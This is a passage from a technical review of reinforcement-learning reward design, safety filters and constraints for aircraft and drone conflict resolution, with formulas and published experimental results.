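Mollinga and van Hoof's weaker network sometimes sent aircraft into spirals. It had a median of five crashes and delayed each aircraft by about 45 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the better network. They suggest that it averaged information about all nearby aircraft and so lost the details of individual ones. Both networks had the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain the spirals. The "tornado" of circling jets in van der Hoff's simulation also had several possible causes.

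Learned controllers may also do badly because learning methods are not yet very good at the task. *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, 2023) found that learned policies could not outperform geometric programs at resolving conflicts directly. Geometric programs calculate a precise manoeuvre with a small detour, and two aircraft running the same program make compatible moves. Learning was more useful for supporting decisions, such as setting speed limits or choosing when aircraft should change layers. The finding predates the newest systems, but it is a reason to compare a learned controller with a geometric one before blaming its reward for poor results.

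### Marks from controller instructors

Project Bluebird, the British research partnership, has tested agents against a standard independent of any reward formula. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes three half-hour exercises from the course for trainee controllers. The developers keep these exercises hidden from the agents until the assessment. Instructors watch each run, write a report and grade safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An assessor then reviews the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory.

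Two agents took the test in January 2025. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation program to search for efficient flight paths. Neither used reinforcement learning. Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four skills. Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, where its designers had made the required exit conditions a fixed constraint. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach.

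In August 2025, after changes to its rules, Hawk passed in controlling, planning and coordination but failed again in safety. The instructors had criticised its short-term plans and missed exit levels, and it improved after its developers addressed both. This casts some doubt on the team's earlier explanation, published by CANSO, that a lack of processing power caused the first failures.

The safety grades show the clearest measured difference between expert judgement and a count of separation losses. Falcon had no losses of separation in any exercise, but the assessor noted several situations where it had not ensured safety. Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout, yet its report listed one unsafe instruction and "six examples of failures to ensure separation". The assessor applied the fail-safe standard of real control, under which a plan that depends on a further instruction can fail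 even if no separation is lost.

Instructors judge this fairly consistently. In a separate check, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs by agents and human trainees. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they were as consistent about agents as about trainees. Their grading is also strict, since a single safety error can greatly lower a grade.

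These results support the argument that separation counts leave out part of safety, but they do not show that training on distance makes the problem worse. Testing that would require instructors to grade policies trained on a closest-intruder reward, ideally at several stages of training. Three half-hour exercises are also too few to estimate a rate of separation losses. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes plans to use the same assessment for another agent, with criteria that include keeping aircraft separated under realistic uncertainty and making decisions that instructors can follow.

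### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could test for proxy failure by training a policy on a reward based on distance to the nearest aircraft and saving copies as its return increases. They would then measure each copy's return and collision risk on the same set of new encounters. These encounters would come from the same kind of traffic as the training, so that researchers don't mistake fragility in unfamiliar traffic for proxy failure.

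| Return in the test | Independent collision risk | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | The reward is still a useful guide |
| Rises | Rises | Proxy failure |
| Falls | Rises | Poor or unstable training |

The collision measure must not reuse the reward's distance formula. Counting NMACs would be independent enough if the simulator checked positions between steps, but good policies produce very few NMACs. If one copy had the two-layer network's estimated rate of 3 NMACs in 12,000 episodes and a later copy had twice that rate, researchers would need about 90,000 test episodes per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

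It would be more efficient to replay each close encounter many times with small disturbances, such as a late response, a missed instruction or an error in reported position. The share of replays that end in an NMAC would provide an estimate of how small the safety margin was, even if the original encounter ended safely. The same tests should record delays and instructions, since a policy could reduce collision risk by making traffic slow or disorderly.

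The experiment would also need a comparison group, such as identical networks trained for the same time on a reward based directly on estimated collision risk. If risk rose late in training under both rewards, that would suggest the learning algorithm was the cause, while a rise under the distance reward alone would suggest it was the distance formula. Each reward would need perhaps ten training runs, because three are too few to separate its effect from random variation between runs.

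Existing systems would be a practical place to start. In their 2019 experiment with intersections, Brittain and Wei found that the policy was approaching a good solution after about 7,500 episodes, and they continued training until 20,000. They reported how many aircraft avoided a loss of separation, and this score was close to its maximum for much of that time. Testing copies of the policy saved during those last 12,500 episodes, or during a repeat of the training, could show whether safety margins grew or shrank while the score barely changed.

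## Changing the reward or limiting the policy

If designers find that a policy's safety margins shrank while its score held steady, they could replace the distance formula with a better measure of collision risk, or restrict what the policy may do so that flaws in the reward matter less. Early stopping and penalties for straying from a trusted policy already try to do the latter. The scores below come from published formulas, and the test results come from simulators.

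### Predicted miss distance

Carvell and colleagues based their safety reward for two aircraft on a forecast. Every six seconds, the simulator projects both aircraft forward over a path of 150 nautical miles and finds the smallest distance between them, m. If their current distance d is less than 150 nautical miles,

safety reward = (d ÷ 150 − 1) × e^(−(m ÷ 5)²)

The second factor is 1 for aircraft on a collision course, 0.37 for a projected miss distance of 5 nautical miles and 0.02 for 10. Two aircraft that will pass exactly at the 5-mile minimum still receive a penalty, which encourages the policy to leave a buffer. The first factor gives the forecast more weight as the aircraft get closer.

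This reward gives different scores to situations that Brittain and Wei's 2019 formula scores alike. Two jets 8 miles apart score −0.95 if they are flying straight at each other and −0.22 if they are on parallel tracks and will pass 6 miles apart.

It also heavily penalizes turning an aircraft away late. Suppose two jets start 120 miles apart on a collision course, closing at 900 knots, and the policy turns one away a minute before they would meet. By then the penalties total about 39 points, before weighting and discounting. The 2019 formula gives no penalty up to that moment, because the jets are still 15 miles apart.

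The forecast does not include how soon the aircraft will meet. Two jets 3.1 miles apart score −0.98 whether one is catching up with the other at 20 knots and will reach it in about nine minutes, or they are closing head-on at 900 knots and will meet in 12 seconds.

A straight-line projection also fails when an intruder turns. Two jets flying side by side at 450 knots, 6 miles apart, score −0.23. If one instantly turns 30 degrees towards the other, the projected minimum distance drops to 1.6 miles and the score to −0.87. The pair will then lose its 5-mile separation in 16 seconds, less than three simulator updates. In Carvell and colleagues' experiment, one policy directs both aircraft, so neither turns unless the policy orders it.

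The buffer takes up airspace. In one published example, the trained policy kept two jets on opposing routes 18 miles apart, more than three times the minimum. That spacing is easy to maintain with two aircraft but might be impossible in a busy sector.

### Time until separation fails

A designer can measure urgency by calculating when two aircraft will first breach the separation minimum, R. If t is the time to closest approach, m the miss distance and **v** the relative velocity, then

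time to loss of separation = t − √(R² − m²) ÷ |**v**|

Two aircraft will not lose separation if m, their distance at closest approach, is at least R, the required minimum. Otherwise, Aziz and Wei use a penalty that grows as the time until loss of separation runs out. With a 3-mile minimum, head-on jets 8 miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 20 seconds left, while a jet catching up to another at 20 knots from the same distance has 15 minutes. If the penalty started two minutes before loss of separation and grew steadily, the head-on pair would receive 83% of the full penalty and the other pair none.

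The penalty changes abruptly at the separation minimum. A predicted pass at 3.1 miles carries no penalty at any speed, while one at 2.9 miles can carry nearly the full penalty. The measure also gives no penalty to an aircraft surrounded by five neighbours on the same heading at the same speed, because no loss of separation is predicted. Under Aziz and Wei's reward, such an aircraft could even earn the full reward for speed.

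### Penalties for every intruder

Adding up the penalties for all intruders makes the total penalty larger when more aircraft are nearby. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) does this for delivery drones. For each of up to five intruders between 100 and 500 metres away, a drone receives −0.1 + 0.0002d, where d is the distance to the intruder in metres. An intruder within 100 metres, which the paper counts as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), adds a further −1.

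A drone with one neighbour at 150 metres scores −0.07. Adding four more neighbours at 160 metres lowers the score to −0.34, whereas a reward based only on the closest intruder would not change.

The table applies these ideas to the jets. The time-based row assumes a 3-mile minimum, a two-minute look-ahead and a weight of 1. In the five-neighbour case, one aircraft is 3.1 miles away and four are 3.2 miles away, all with the same velocity as the ownship.

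| Safety term | In trail at 3.1 miles | Head-on at 3.1 miles | Five neighbours | Head-on at 8 miles | 8 miles apart, will pass at 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula, nearest only | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 2019 formula, summed | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.42 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Projected minimum, worst pair only | −0.67 | −0.98 | −0.67 | −0.95 | −0.22 |
| Projected minimum, summed | −0.67 | −0.98 | −3.27 | −0.95 | −0.22 |
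| Time to loss of separation | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.83 | 0 |

Summing the projected penalties separates the most cases, but it also penalises five steady neighbours more than three times as heavily as an imminent head-on collision. Summing plain distance penalties has a similar fault, because two drones at 300 metres add up to a slightly larger penalty than one at 101 metres. A policy could therefore reduce its penalty by moving close to one neighbour to get away from two others.

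A sum also doesn't account for the neighbours' directions. Five drones about 160 metres from another drone produce the same total penalty whether they surround it evenly or are all ahead of it, spaced just over 100 metres apart. In the first case, any lasting change of velocity takes it within 100 metres of one of them, while in the second it can still move away in any direction within an arc of about 130 degrees.

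Zongo and colleagues trained their policy with false position reports but calculated the reward from true positions, so the policy had a reason to allow for errors. NMACs stayed near zero until about 35% of observations were false. At 95%, there were about 5 per episode, compared with 18 for a policy trained on accurate positions. Both policies used the summed reward, so the result does not show whether summing helped. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot separate one drone's contribution to a safe outcome from its neighbour's.

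Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, summed penalties over every intruder at the same flight level. In their densest traffic, the policy succeeded in 94.1% of cases and had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. They attribute these results to a network that can keep several manoeuvres as options and to training in gradually denser traffic.

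The policy observes only the three nearest aircraft, so a fourth can lower the reward without appearing in the observation. The penalty is 0.5 for each intruder between 200 metres and 10 km away and 1 for each one closer, so two intruders at 9 km incur the same penalty as one NMAC.

### Tuning the reward against outside measures

A reward with several terms needs weights, which designers can choose by testing trained policies on measures that are not part of the reward. In *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022) did this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for a network that issues turn, climb and descent commands to prevent imminent collisions.

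The reward had four penalties. The team fixed the penalty for an NMAC at 1 and let the penalties for giving an instruction (an "alert"), reversing one and ending one vary between 0 and 1. They used a surrogate optimiser to choose which values to try. It builds a statistical approximation that takes less computation than the full test, and uses it to pick promising settings.

For each setting, the team trained three networks for six hours each and ran them through 50,000 simulated encounters. Half of those encounters would have ended in an NMAC if the aircraft had taken no action. The team kept the best network and compared its rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals with those of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones:

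score for one measure = ½ × (measured rate ÷ ACAS Xu's rate)² − ½

The optimiser tried to lower a weighted sum of NMACs (0.05), alerts (0.80) and reversals (0.15). After testing 147 settings, the team chose one of the stable ones.

| System | NMACs | Alerts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set costs | 0.62% | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Tuned costs | 0.24% | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 0.10% | 19.5% | 0.29% |

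Tuning reduced NMACs by 61% and reversals by 75%, but increased alerts by 35%. The tuned penalty for an alert was 0.0007, a fourteenth of the hand-set value, so part of the safety gain came from letting the network intervene more often. The tuned network still had about 2.4 times as many NMACs as ACAS Xu. Some of its improvement may not hold for new traffic, because the final test reused the encounters from the tuning.

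The tuning targets are also proxies under optimisation pressure. With these weights, a 1% cut in alerts outweighs a 14% rise in NMACs when both rates are at their targets. Cone and colleagues weighted alerts so heavily because many networks had learned to alert in almost every encounter. That correction is sensible, but the resulting trade-off between alerts and NMACs would be a poor definition of safety.

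Behaviour that the three measures don't track can also get worse unnoticed. When an intruder is 10,000 feet straight ahead, the tuned network commands a right turn and a descent together. The team would have preferred a single manoeuvre first and a combined one only if that failed. They found the problem by inspecting plots of the policy.

Networks trained on identical rewards could also behave very differently. For one of the five best-scoring settings, the three networks alerted in 19%, 32% and 92% of encounters. Choosing the best of the three networks hides such instability, so the team rejected that setting.

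### How the costs in ACAS X differ

Engineers had already used the surrogate optimiser to tune the costs in ACAS X. There the optimiser works with a calculated table instead of a trained network. For every state in a large grid, a program repeatedly updates

value of a state = highest, over all actions, of (reward + sum of each next state's probability × its value)

The program then stores the value of each action in each state in a table. The same costs always produce the same table, so a change in the test results comes from a change in the costs, not from luck in training.

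The probabilities also account for much of what a straight-line projection leaves out. If the model gives an intruder some chance of turning towards the ownship, the penalty for the resulting NMAC is weighted by that chance. The quality of the result therefore depends on how well the model represents intruder behaviour. Cone and colleagues say that a full three-dimensional table would take terabytes of memory, so ACAS Xu uses separate tables for horizontal and vertical manoeuvres.

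### Caps in place of prices

When the reward includes a penalty for breaches, a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh the penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning instead maximises the return while keeping the expected value of a quantity such as the number of breaches below a limit.

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a cost limit and a penalty can favor different policies. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. With a cost limit of 8, only the second is acceptable. If the designer instead subtracts a penalty of λ per unit of cost from the return, the policies score 90 − 12λ and 70 − 5λ, so the first scores higher when λ is below about 2.86.

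The usual training method searches for the right price automatically:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + step size × (measured cost − limit)

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that λ increases when costs exceed the limit and otherwise decreases or stays constant. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) compares this method with constrained policy optimisation for choosing mission routes. Constrained policy optimisation applies the limit at every update. If no nearby policy meets the limit, the update only reduces the cost.

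A strict cap on collisions would stop a policy from choosing to collide in AAM-Gym, where colliding scores better than trailing another air taxi for 16 steps. But the cap applies to an average, so a limit of 0.01 steps in loss of separation per flight allows a one-step breach on one flight in 100, or a ten-step breach on one flight in 1,000. The policy also gains nothing by staying below the limit if breaches save time. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), on self-driving cars, describes a variant that learns a separate λ for each state so that safe situations cannot offset dangerous ones.

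The designer still has to choose what to cap. A limit on losses of separation, like the 2019 formula, does not account for how close aircraft get once inside the minimum. Training can also be difficult. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) say in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that the method with an adjustable penalty weight is often unstable in practice. Li and colleagues first wrote their 10 km minimum as a constraint, then turned it into a penalty so that the policy could explore more freely.

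### Filtering instructions or observations

A safety filter checks each instruction and replaces it if it looks dangerous. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested one on drones that control only their speed. It uses a control barrier function, h, which is meant to be positive when a pair of drones is safe:

h = |**r**|² − 100² + α(**r** · **v**)

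Here **r** is the relative position in metres, **v** is the relative velocity, and α is a number of seconds that sets how much closing speed matters. The filter accepts an instruction only if h will keep at least 80% of its value over the next second. If every instruction meets that condition, a positive h never becomes negative.

With α at 5 seconds, two drones flying 300 metres apart, one behind the other at the same speed, have an h of 80,000. If they are flying at each other at 20 metres per second each, h is only 20,000, so the filter distinguishes two situations that a distance reward treats as the same. In the head-on case, however, h must be at least 16,000 a second later, and slowing down, speeding up and holding speed would all leave it below that. The filter could then only choose the least bad instruction. Its guarantee assumes that an acceptable instruction always exists, that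 the drones move as predicted and that their position estimates allow for the true error.

Zongo and Wei added position and speed errors designed to hide danger, in episodes with about 65 drones. Filtering the instructions made no measurable difference to safety, but with α at 20 seconds, filtering was worse than no filter. They suggest that the filter looks only one step ahead and so interrupts longer sequences of speed changes that the policy had learned.

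They then filtered the observations instead, giving the policy the most dangerous arrangement of traffic consistent with the reported positions. At the best setting, this made two drones appear up to 84 metres closer along each axis. Averaged over all error levels, NMACs (here, passes within 100 metres) fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode.

When the position reports were accurate, the same filter raised NMACs from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. That is about 2 versus 8 NMACs in 100 episodes, too few to be sure of the size of the increase. Zongo and Wei also expect longer flights, because the drones slow down more often. Filtering observations provides no guarantee of its own. It relies on the policy's learned responses, so a flaw from the original reward can remain.

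### Guarantees for two aircraft that fail for three

Choi and colleagues built a filter that accounts for more than the next step. For each possible position and velocity of two air taxis, a program calculates how far apart they would be at their closest point if both manoeuvred as well as possible to stay apart. If that distance is at least the safety distance, the pair is in the safe set. The filter changes instructions that would take the pair out of this set.

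This guarantee depends on how the aircraft can move. The air taxis in the model fly at 60 to 175 knots, turn at up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, decelerate at up to 1 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Both aircraft must know their relative position and follow compatible filters. A stricter version assumes the other aircraft makes the worst possible manoeuvre, including a turn towards the ownship, but it needs more room. *Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) also relies on cooperation, giving each of two aeroplanes half the responsibility for staying apart.

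With three aircraft, the guarantee can fail even if every pair starts in its safe set. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, an air taxi meets a second one approaching at an angle and a third flying in the opposite direction. The filter keeps the first two apart when they are alone, but when the third is present, the aircraft come closer than the safety distance even though all of them are trying to stay apart. The manoeuvre that resolves one conflict prevents them from resolving another, much as neighbours box in the jet in the five-aircraft example.

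Their remedy combines a filter with a reward. The filter deals with the most urgent neighbour, and a learned policy tries to keep the aircraft out of situations with several neighbours. The penalty applies only if at least two others are within a conflict range, which is 4,600 feet for a safety distance of 2,200 feet. For each of them it is

(conflict range − distance) × distance × closing speed

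The penalty is zero when five neighbours fly steadily alongside, because none is closing. At a constant closing speed, the penalty peaks at 2,300 feet and then shrinks as the aircraft get closer. This would be a serious flaw without the filter, but almost all of the decline occurs inside the safety distance, and the filter should have acted before the aircraft got that close. The team's method still does not guarantee safety for a whole group, because one pair's avoidance manoeuvres can interfere with another's.

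### Choosing among calculated manoeuvres

A conventional program can also handle the geometry while a learned policy chooses the program's settings. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning* (Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2022) used this arrangement, as did the same researchers' study of secondary conflicts, and found fewer losses of separation than with fixed settings. Learned policies have since improved. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that a policy giving speed and heading instructions directly had consistently fewer losses of separation than the same geometric method.

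NASA's design, described by Balachandran, Bajaj and colleagues in *A Learning-Based Guidance Selection Mechanism*, restricts the network further. The network chooses only which of four things to change: the drone's heading, ground speed, vertical speed or altitude. A program called DAIDALUS calculates the ranges of each that will keep the drone well clear of other traffic. DAIDALUS's developers used a proof-checking system to prove that its logic is correct.

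The reward deducts 2,000 times the worst loss of well clear and 1,000 times the largest deviation from the flight plan, and adds 1,000 for arriving. If DAIDALUS offers a conflict-free manoeuvre of every type, a bad trade-off between these terms can cause an awkward detour but not a predicted conflict. The proof covers each individual manoeuvre, regardless of how the network selects it.

DAIDALUS works from the intruder's current position and velocity, so if the intruder turns later, it can end up in the path of a manoeuvre that was clear when the network chose it. Balachandran and colleagues also warn that a learned selector can behave unpredictably over a series of choices.

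A given type of manoeuvre cannot resolve every encounter. In nearly head-on encounters, the intruder entered the protected zone whatever speed the drone chose, so the network had to learn to climb or descend instead. Safety in those cases still depended on the learned choice, and therefore on the reward. The published tests used one intruder and a protected zone with a radius of 20 metres. They show which manoeuvres the network preferred, but not how often the aircraft lost separation.
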